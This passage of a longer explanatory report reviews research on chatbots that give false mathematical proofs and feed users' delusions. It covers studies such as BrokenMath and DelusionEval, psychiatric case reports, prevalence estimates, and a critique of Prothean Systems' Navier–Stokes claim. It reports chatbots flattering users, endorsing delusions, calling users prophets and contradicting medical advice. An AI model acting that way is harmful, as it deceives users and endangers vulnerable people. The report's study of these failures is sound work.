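A model can produce a false proof without three weeks of conversation. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested whether models would prove false theorems on request, with no earlier conversation to influence them. They collected more than 600 problems from high-school competitions held in 2025, recent enough that most of the models had probably not seen the answers in training. GPT-5-mini used the solutions to turn each problem into a false but plausible statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false, which left 504. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

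A model failed if it missed the flaw and produced a "proof". GPT-5 did best of the ten models and still failed 29.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 37.5% of the time, Grok 4 43.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%. Models that scored higher on the original problems were usually less sycophantic, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-highest score on those problems and the worst failure rate on the false ones. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 95% of a sample of 250.

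On the problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. This suggests that some of what the test counts as sycophancy is a failure to find the error, but a user who cannot check the proof gets a false one either way. An unsolved research problem is far harder than anything in the test, so a chatbot asked in January 2026 to prove one of the Clay statements may well have been even more likely to produce a false proof, though nobody measured this.

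According to the news report *Are you the asshole?*, Petrov and colleagues also found that models were even more likely to give false proofs of invalid theorems they had invented themselves. That is close to Brooks's situation, since ChatGPT had supplied much of the theory it was endorsing. Better prompts and extra training reduced the failures in the tests but did not eliminate them.

### Which models have improved

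The best evidence on long conversations comes from people who went through a spiral. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users, mostly with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used. They gave each newer model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply. They then put the original chatbot's reply back and repeated the test at the user's next message, so the newer model could not steer the conversation somewhere better. Another model judged each reply for 16 behaviours. The table gives results for the four that the paper groups as delusional, including endorsing the user's delusion.

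| Model | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

The original replies scored 86.2%, but the researchers had chosen those passages because the chatbot behaved badly in them. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's new replies, which scored about a half, with GPT-5.4's, which scored less than a sixth. That is a large improvement, although GPT-4o had been worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Longer reasoning before each answer made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's results.

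Other companies' results were mixed. Larger or newer versions of Gemini were not reliably better. A group of behaviours that includes expressing romantic feelings for the user was more common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). A chatbot that rarely feeds delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely fed them, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the passages that called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

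In a separate 2026 study of five models, covered by 404 Media, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest with a user who showed signs of delusion, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the least safe. The safer models also became more cautious as the chats went on. Moore and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, whose rate of delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points with each additional 100 earlier messages, even after they allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown it. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4 was continuing a chat history that another chatbot had written, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

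Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's models improved after GPT-4o, and weaker evidence about other companies' models. *DelusionEval* draws on only 18 people, its automatic judge agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, and it leaves out the memory features of real products. It also dates from August 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

### What other users describe

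Other users have had experiences similar to Brooks's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. One of the 19 had discussed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot before trying to found a church.

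*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with nine people from an online community for those who had been through a spiral. The study, also at Stanford, had 15 participants by April 2026. Their conversations with chatbots had covered subjects including astrophysics, quantum physics, cryptography, coding and mathematics. Some described the appeal as recognition rather than science. One called it a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered", and another felt that the chatbot was planting seeds of grandiosity.

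Some of the people whom Yang and colleagues interviewed had rejected the concerns of family members and others around them. Looking back, one interviewee said, "I was just wrong." Several of Brooks's friends came to believe in his theory too, which made them less of a check on him. Early on, his best friend saw a screenshot and replied that Brooks might be onto something.

These accounts come from people who now regard the experience as harmful, and many came through support groups. Brooks belongs to one and helped put the Stanford researchers in touch with participants. People who still believe in their discovery are unlikely to join such a group, as are people who dropped a bad idea after an evening. The studies describe what spirals are like for people who recognise them, but they can't show how often grand claims made with AI come from spirals.

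### What carries over to the January claim

The Brooks case shows that a person with no history of mental illness can sincerely believe in a worthless mathematical discovery, even after repeatedly asking whether it is real. Moss could therefore be sincere even if her proofs were wrong. But *BrokenMath* shows that a single request can produce a false proof, so a false proof is not evidence of a delusional spiral. Moss may have spent weeks talking to a chatbot, or she may have asked one question and trusted the answer.

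Even if the woman had been through a similar spiral, that would not show whether she was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputed the point about cannabis. The therapist he began seeing that July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had also given up the belief once he had an outside opinion, which people with delusions typically do not do. The two professionals disagreed about Brooks even though his every message is on record, so a stranger's announcement on social media is far too little to base a diagnosis on.

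A transcript from Moss would help with narrower questions, such as whether she or the model proposed the main ideas, whether she asked it to find errors or to encourage her, and how it responded to any doubts she had. The transcript would also identify the model, which matters because failure rates differ so widely between models.

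## A hospital case of psychosis during chatbot use

Allan Brooks's transcript shows his belief growing, but a transcript alone can't show whether he was ill. In a case from California, doctors had both the chat logs and the patient. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, called Ms. A, who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the four authors work, it is probably the first clinically described case of its kind in a peer-reviewed journal. Ms. A made no scientific claim, but her case helps in judging one because it shows how much doctors had to find out before they could diagnose her, and even then the diagnosis was not precise.

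### Two hospital stays

Ms. A was a medical professional who understood how language models work and had worked with them, though never with chatbots. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and her records listed depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been manic or psychotic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

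She began using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Some of her questions were routine, but others were about her brother, a software engineer. He had been dead for three years, and she wanted to know whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover. She stayed up a second night, giving ChatGPT details about him to "unlock" more information and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

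ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. Her speech was fast and hard to interrupt, and her thoughts jumped from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, which she took with clonazepam as needed for sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis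 of "unspecified psychosis", and the doctors had yet to rule out bipolar disorder.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. The service had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, the belief about her brother returned after she lost sleep because of air travel. She also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Cariprazine worked again, and she left hospital after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

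The relapse does not show which factor mattered, because almost all of them had returned together: the stimulant, the antidepressant, the lost sleep and the heavy chatbot use. She was also not taking an antipsychotic. The main difference from the first episode was that ChatGPT encouraged her much less, which Pierre and colleagues see as some evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. This evidence is weak, because someone who has already had one episode may need less to trigger another.

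### What the doctors had to go on

The woman's doctors could hear her pressured speech, which pointed towards mania. Her history included stimulant use, lost sleep and what she described as a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking". The doctors learned from her chat logs that ChatGPT had helped strengthen her belief that she could talk to her dead brother, as well as featuring in it. They also saw how she responded to treatment and what happened when it stopped. A news item would probably have reported only the belief about her brother. A reporter who asked her friends might have heard that a healthy young professional lost touch with reality after a night or two with a chatbot.

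Doctors also have to consider physical illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Someone who had seen only the messages might have blamed the chatbot alone, but the girl also had a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, a fast pulse and a slight fever, so her doctors arranged extensive physical tests.

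Doctors can miss psychotic symptoms even when they examine a patient. A Danish man in his twenties told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, and nobody asked further. When he left hospital after five days, his doctors thought he was no longer psychotic. He later said that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. Months afterwards, his psychiatrist read the full chat log, which finally showed his grandiosity clearly enough to settle the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

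*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that psychiatrists ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, to catch such cases earlier. This "technological history" would cover which systems a patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is sentient, which decisions it has influenced, and how the patient copes without it.

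### Mistake, overvalued idea, delusion or mania

Suppose somebody announces a proof of a famous conjecture, and the proof is wrong. If this is an ordinary mistake, the person's confidence follows the evidence. Shown the line that fails, they withdraw the claim or try to repair it. (Trying to repair it is no bad sign, as mathematicians do this all the time.)

An overvalued idea takes up far more of a person's life than the evidence warrants, but the person can usually see why others doubt it. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, describes a relative who thinks the usual theory of evolution cannot work and has developed a replacement based on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. The relative is happily married, ran a successful business and doesn't mention the theory unless somebody else does. Chatbots have made it easier for him to research and write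 about it. Alexander concludes that this is not psychosis, but finds it hard to say where psychosis begins.

A person with a delusion keeps believing it even after a clear demonstration that it is wrong. A delusional author might think that the referee who found the error is part of a plot to suppress the proof. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, also excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious, so holding that belief is hardly enough for a diagnosis on its own.

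Mania affects mood and energy more than belief. The person sleeps little without feeling tired, talks fast and has grand plans. A manic person can also have delusions, and is then psychotic as well. A clinician who suspects mania would ask how the person slept last week before asking about the theorem. Sleep loss can be both a symptom and a cause of mania. Alexander explains that most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, but a few become less tired and can sleep less and less until they stop sleeping at all. He suggests that a thrilling belief could start the same cycle by keeping someone awake, since tiredness then clouds their thinking and makes the belief harder to question.

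Hallucinations are rare in reported chatbot cases, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Ms. A had signs of psychosis besides delusions, but even with all the evidence they had, Pierre and colleagues could only narrow her condition to brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis.

A false belief in one's own scientific discovery could fall under any of these headings, and it can move between them. Moore and colleagues found new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, in the chat logs of 9 of their 19 users. They cite models of psychosis in which an overvalued idea is more likely to become a delusion if the person hears only uncritical agreement. Brooks had the kind of conversation that carries this risk, though he gave up his belief.

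Telling these states apart from a written account is hard even for people with clinical experience. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 reports of harm that a support group had gathered, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, of which 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 16 a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. But the paired raters disagreed about whether delusions were present in 29.2% of the reports, and a third rater had to decide. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the accounts were often too brief to show how firmly somebody held a belief or whether they had tested it.

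### The dispute over cause

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, he argued that the exchanges feel realistic while the technology behind them is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard had no patients to report yet, so he invented examples. In one, a person spends all night with a chatbot, develops a hypothesis about carbon reduction that will save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

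Researchers still disagree about whether chatbots induce psychosis, worsen an existing illness or merely give the delusions a subject. The last view fits a long history of delusions about technology. In 1919 a classic paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients had delusions about radio and television. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, describes recent patients who felt that their phones were reading their thoughts. If chatbots are only the latest subject for such delusions, these patients would have become ill anyway, with delusions about something else. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who wrote up Ms. A's case, told UCSF about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom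 of the mania rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom.

One objection to this view is that a chatbot, unlike a television, replies to its user. In Ms. A's logs, ChatGPT's replies about her brother became more encouraging as she became more convinced. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. Their conclusion is about how the delusions took shape and doesn't settle whether she would have become psychotic that week without ChatGPT. Live Science reported that Amandeep Jutla, an outside neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, thought it unlikely that the chatbot alone was to blame.

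The Danish man's case is better evidence that a chatbot can induce psychosis. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. Over eight weeks of intense use, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and had a way of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but there is no way to test this. He was also finishing a master's thesis while both his parents were seriously ill and another close relative was dying, and a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood anyway.

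A chatbot can also do harm in an illness it did not start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose manic episode it attributes to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

A Danish study of health records covers more patients, but in less detail. Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the records of roughly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, Futurism reported. Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 patients. Patients prone to delusions or mania seemed to be at particular risk. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers caution that the study does not document a direct causal link. They also think there are many more cases, since they could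 find only what clinicians had written down.

The most informative study so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. They looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, read the notes that matched and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They then sorted these by the part the chatbot had played:

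| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: worsened symptoms that were already there | 18 |
| Object: became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Coauthor: built up a harmful story with the user | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, though the chatbot was a catalyst in only three cases. Both can be true because a first episode usually builds up over time, and a chatbot can amplify symptoms that no doctor has seen yet. Twenty-five of the patients had also taken psychiatric medication before. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable.

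This favours the view that chatbots mostly worsen an illness already under way, but the classification is less reliable than it appears in the table. The raters had clinicians' notes but no chat logs, the categories have not been clinically validated, and two raters agreed on 83.3% of cases. The raters may have found no chatbots acting as coauthors because only a log would show a delusion growing turn by turn. Ms. A's doctors had logs, and their description sounds a good deal like coauthorship.

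Better evidence would have to include people who came to no harm. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody has good figures on the many users who talk to chatbots intensively and stay well. Without those figures, researchers cannot tell whether heavy users become psychotic more often than similar people who rarely use a chatbot. UCSF and Stanford planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records. It should show more clearly what happens in these conversations, but a study of patients alone would not compare rates of psychosis between heavy and light users.

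The uncertainty about cause is one reason not to make "AI psychosis" a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues see benefits in a diagnosis, which would make doctors more likely to ask about chatbots and let researchers agree on what they were counting. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and a well-known label can change how people understand their own experiences, particularly if they first come across it online or in a chatbot conversation.

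### How common it is

Nobody has counted the people whom chatbots have made ill. The figures in circulation measure other things, over different periods and in different groups.

The most quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been unwell that week even if ChatGPT had never existed, so the figure doesn't measure harm done by chatbots. It may also be a poor count of unwell users. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

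This effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 users in every million show such signs and the detector finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 600 people. The detector then flags about 690 users per million, or 0.07%, but only 13% of them are true cases. A detector that missed most cases would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

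Alexander's estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 people a year came from asking his blog's readers about the people around them. He did not tell them the subject in advance, so that interest in it would not affect who answered. The 4,156 who replied reported 77 cases among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Assuming that this comes to 150 people per reader, the rate is

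$$\frac{77}{4{,}156\times 150}=\frac{77}{623{,}400}\approx\frac{1}{8{,}000},$$

which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. As a check, he used the same method to estimate how many people have an identical twin or are called Michael, and got close to the true rates. That is reassuring about the 150, but people are much more likely to know a friend's name than a friend's private delusions.

The stricter figure rests on very few cases. Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions, and six of those did not seem psychotic. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other major risk factors and 16 had only picked up odd ideas (one of his examples was becoming a mathematical crackpot). The remaining six had become fully psychotic with no risk factor that the reader mentioned. A friend may not know about risk factors, though. Someone unaware of Ms. A's stimulant use and lost sleep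 could easily have described her in a way that put her among the six.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. It found severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, it found signs that this had happened, for example that the user had acted on a false belief. In some severe cases, Claude had assured users that they were prophets or divine beings.

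Neither percentage measures how often psychosis occurs. The severe category includes confirming a delusion, but also made-up information, which a mentally healthy person might believe. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a model could achieve that while rating every moderate case as severe. Anthropic puts moderate cases at about 1 in 245 conversations, so if the model had wrongly rated even a tenth of these as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe total. The figures could also be too low, because the screening may have removed long technical conversations in which a false discovery developed, and somebody who acts on a false belief may never mention it to Claude. Complaints would miss many of these cases too, since in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those who seemed to have acted on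 false beliefs still tended to give Claude a thumbs-up.

The Vanderbilt study has the best-supported cases, because clinicians had seen the patients. Its 28 cases are 0.013% of the people who received mental health care there. This rate is hardly comparable with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of all ChatGPT users in a single week, whereas the Vanderbilt rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues nevertheless say that their result "converges with" OpenAI's. The Danish count of 38 in about 54,000 is 0.07%, about five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it includes harms other than psychosis. Both hospital figures also depend on whether a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. If psychiatrists start asking routinely, as Bergson and colleagues recommend, the recorded rate will probably rise even if no more people fall ill.

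## Prothean Systems: a company's failed Navier–Stokes proof

Early in 2026, at about the time of Moss's posts, the company Prothean Systems also announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. No connection between the two claims is known. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer with a background in physics, criticized Prothean's claim on his website, aphyr.com. His post probably dates from the first week of February, because it appeared the week after Anthropic released its study of Claude conversations, which Sharma and colleagues submitted on 27 January. The exact date of Prothean's announcement is unknown.

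Prothean published a paper and an online demonstration, which it described as "immediate, verifiable evidence" of its proof. The paper is known only through Kingsbury, who quotes a few sentences and does not go through the proof line by line. He critiques what the company said it had proved and what the demonstration's code does.

### The benchmark claim of October 2025

In October 2025 Prothean announced that it had "surpassed AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Prothean's main evidence was a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. It said its system solved all 400 tasks in 0.887 seconds. The best entry in that year's official competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

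Kingsbury responded in *Notes on Prothean AI* that the benchmark did not have 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Kingsbury later wrote that the benchmark had only 120 tasks, which leaves out the training tasks. The number 400 may come from the older ARC-AGI-1, which had a public training set of that size. Prothean's instructions for checking the result pointed to a nonexistent file in the older benchmark's repository. If the company used those training tasks, a perfect score would mean little, because the answers are public.

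Prothean invited researchers to verify its work but had not published the code they would need. Kingsbury read the code behind the demonstrations on its website. The last two rows of the table come from his second look, in 2026.

| What Prothean advertised | What Kingsbury found |
|---|---|
| An assistant with "no servers" and "zero uploads" | One question triggered two Wikipedia queries and ten messages to an online database |
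| "Memory DNA", a compression system with nine tiers | One call to a free compression library |
| "Guardian", which checks every operation and enforces alignment | A search for three text patterns, such as email addresses |
| "Semantic bridging" between two concepts | A count of the letters in both, then words from a fixed list |
| Compression by meaning, at ratios above 800 to 1 | The ordinary method used in .zip files, with invented progress messages |
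| Performance predictions for a user's car | Numbers computed from the characters of the vehicle's identification number |

Simple arithmetic reveals some of the faults. Prothean's white paper defined a "transcendence score" by taking a weighted average of four qualities, each between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 1.618 and keeping only the part after the decimal point. A system with an average of 0.61 therefore scores 0.987, one with 0.62 scores 0.003, and a perfect system scores 0.618. The stated reductions for the nine compression tiers total 113%, which is more than the whole file. If each tier instead shrinks what the previous one left, about 27% of the file remains, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The later paper mentions a ratio of 800 to 1, though Prothean may have meant a different system.

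Kingsbury believed that large language models had produced most of Prothean's material. He inferred this from the prose style and the code's change history, which are reasonable evidence but not proof. He gave no separate evidence about who or what wrote the Navier–Stokes paper, so AI's role in it is unknown. He did mention the paper alongside other AI-written nonsense he had recently come across, including a document that praised one of his programs for avoiding a start-up delay that the program actually had.

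### "This system achieves both"

According to the passage Kingsbury quotes, the Clay prize is for proving either that smooth solutions always exist or that some specific starting conditions lead to blow-up. Prothean's next sentence was "This system achieves both."

Kingsbury objected that the two answers cannot both be true. If every smooth starting flow stays smooth, none can blow up. He compared the claim to being asked whether all apples are green or at least one is red, and replying that both are true. He concluded that Prothean had not understood the question.

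His objection is right about the problem as Prothean stated it, but a little too strong for the official version, in which only the breakdown statements allow an outside force. Statements A and C could therefore both be true, though each would need its own theorem. This reading doesn't fit Prothean's summary, which attributes the blow-up to the starting conditions and doesn't mention a force.

A contradiction like this shows that at least one half of the claim is false, but not which half. Somebody would have to read the argument to rule out a correct proof of the other half. But an author who had proved either statement would know which one, and would have no reason to claim its opposite as well.

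### A fluid without pressure

Prothean's demonstration showed points moving on a screen. In one of its "solutions" they all collapsed to a single spot, and in another they flew away from the centre. Kingsbury objected that both violate the second Navier–Stokes equation, $\nabla\cdot u=0$, which means the fluid cannot compress or expand.

The calculation is short. If the velocity at the point $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ is $(-x_1,-x_2,-x_3)$, everything moves straight towards the centre, and

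$$\nabla\cdot u=-1-1-1=-3,$$

so the fluid is being compressed. Changing the last component to $2x_3$ gives $-1-1+2=0$, which is allowed. The fluid still closes in from the sides, but it escapes upwards and downwards. Seen from above, this legitimate flow would also look like points converging on the centre. A picture alone therefore can't prove Kingsbury's objection. The blow-up in OpenAI's later proof involves inward motion too, in a vortex that spirals in and stretches like spaghetti, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes it.

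The code rules out that defence. Kingsbury, who has written several programs for simulating physical systems, found that each point moved independently of all the others. The program gave it one of four kinds of push and slowed it in proportion to its speed, so that its velocity $v$ obeyed

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a-cv,$$

where $a$ is the push and $c$ sets the strength of the drag. The program advanced this in small time steps by Euler's method, which is a standard way to approximate any such equation and has nothing to do with Euler's equations for fluids. For a parcel of real fluid, the right side would be $\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f$. Only the outside push appears in both. The drag is no substitute for viscosity. If a whole body of fluid moves at one constant velocity, viscosity leaves it alone, but Prothean's drag would bring it to a stop.

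Leaving out the pressure matters even more. Suppose a force pulls fluid at rest equally from all sides towards a centre. An incompressible fluid stays where it is, because the pressure rises towards the centre until it balances the pull. Pressure likewise keeps the sea from collapsing under the Earth's gravity. Prothean's points fell inwards because the program had no pressure to oppose the pull.

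Even a simple fluid simulator deals with this. The computer scientist Jos Stam designed a well-known one for computer graphics. As Peyré (2026), in *Stable fluids*, explains, it carries the velocity along with the flow, smooths it to imitate viscosity, and then removes any compression. In a repeating flow, one can write the velocity as a sum of waves, and the last step changes the strength $\hat u$ of each wave to

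$$\hat u-\frac{k\,(k\cdot\hat u)}{|k|^2},$$

where $k$ is the direction in which the wave varies. The subtraction removes the part of the velocity that points along $k$, which is exactly the part that squeezes or spreads the fluid. Prothean's program had no such step and, since its points never affected one another, nothing for the step to act on.

The collapse on the screen wasn't a singularity either. In a blow-up the speed becomes infinite, whereas points that gather at a centre under drag can slow down and stop there. The demonstration therefore supports neither half of Prothean's claim. That doesn't refute whatever argument the paper made, but Prothean had offered the demonstration as evidence for it.

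### Checks for a doubtful proof

Much of this scrutiny required no training in fluid mechanics, and readers can check other claimed proofs the same way. These checks can't show that a proof is correct, but they quickly catch many bad ones.

The theorem is the best place to start. A serious paper on this problem should state near the beginning which of the four Clay statements it proves and whether the equations include an outside force. OpenAI's paper names C and D. If an author instead claims to have "solved the equations", or to have proved both smoothness and breakdown, a reader can stop there and ask what the claim is.

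The next check is for unproved assumptions, because a proof can be valid and still assume the hard part. For example, an author who assumes that the integral of $|u|^3$ stays bounded can get smoothness from the theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, but proving that bound is the hard part. Such an assumption may appear as a "natural condition" or a "physical requirement", so it helps to list every assumption and check whether the author proves it. A conditional result is fine if the author labels it as one. *A Structural Reduction of the 3D Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem* (2025) opens by stating that it is not a proof. It identifies two inequalities that would imply smoothness and leaves proving them to future AI systems.

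Simulations are a common substitute for proof. A computer can follow a million starting flows and find every one smooth, but statement A covers infinitely many. Breakdown is hard to confirm by simulation because a simulation divides space into cells of some fixed size, while a singularity forms at ever smaller scales. Speeds that climb steeply in the simulation might level off at scales too small for it to resolve. Simulation can suggest what to prove, and it can form part of a proof if its errors are strictly bounded. A film of moving dots provides neither the understanding nor the certainty that the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* gives as reasons for wanting a proof.

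Readers can also check the references, because language models sometimes invent plausible ones. Searching for a paper's exact title takes a minute. If the paper exists, the reader can open it and see whether it contains the result that the author attributes to it. Readers can also check whether the data and code are available. Prothean's dead link and missing repository would have stopped anyone trying to reproduce its benchmark score. By contrast, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a Lean version that others could run.

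Prothean's semantic tool would have given "cat" and "dog" the same similarity rating as "war" and "tea", because each pair has six letters in total.

Honest authors sometimes mistype links or miscount tasks, so a single mistake of this kind may be innocent. But several mistakes in the parts an author expects people to check are a good reason not to spend a week checking the harder parts.

### False claims, fraud or illness

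No reply from Prothean to either of Kingsbury's posts has surfaced. According to Kingsbury, by February 2026 the company had collected no ARC-AGI-2 prize money and seemed to have dropped the claim. Mathematicians normally deal with a bad proof more openly. In 2006 another paper raised hopes of a Navier–Stokes solution, but its author withdrew it because of a "serious flaw", according to *On the heels of the possible proof*, a short post on the blog kottke.org.

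Kingsbury called Prothean's answer "deeply silly" and its statements false, and he objected to the company selling licences to organisations. He did not say that anyone there was ill, nor did he accuse them of fraud, which he said means intentionally making false claims. He asked what to call it when somebody overlooks a language model's mistakes or sincerely repeats its output, and left the question open. A reader can tell from the code that a progress message is invented, but not whether the people who published it knew.

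He came closest to discussing mental health in *Notes on Prothean AI*, where he warned that people who talk to language models a lot, including experts, can convince themselves that they have awakened one or made a scientific breakthrough. The warning is general, but it directly follows his remark that language models had probably produced Prothean's material, so readers may well apply it to the people behind the company. It would have been fairer to publish the warning separately.

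Even so, Kingsbury treated Prothean more carefully than Baza's scientists reportedly treated Moss. He published his criticism on his own website, quoted the claims he disputed and reproduced the code, so readers could check him. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if Prothean had been one person, but that he went ahead because several people were apparently involved and they said they were looking for investors. Moss is a private individual who is not known to have sought investment. She also could not answer the remark about "AI psychosis" with mathematics, whereas Prothean could have answered Kingsbury by publishing its repository or naming the Clay statement it claimed to have proved.

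## What specialists were doing with AI on fluid equations in January 2026

Specialists were already using AI to look for singularities in fluid equations in January 2026, the month when, according to Baza, Moss announced her solution. On 9 January *Quanta Magazine* described the most prominent effort, by more than 20 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, including Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Ching-Yao Lai of Stanford. Their paper, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025), had come out the previous September. It reported new candidate singularities in three equations simpler than Navier–Stokes, which the researchers found with small neural networks they had designed for the task.

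### Turning a blow-up into a fixed shape

Since a simulation can't follow a flow all the way to a singularity, the researchers looked only for self-similar blow-ups, in which each later stage is a smaller, steeper copy of an earlier one. The shape stops changing if one zooms in at the right rate.

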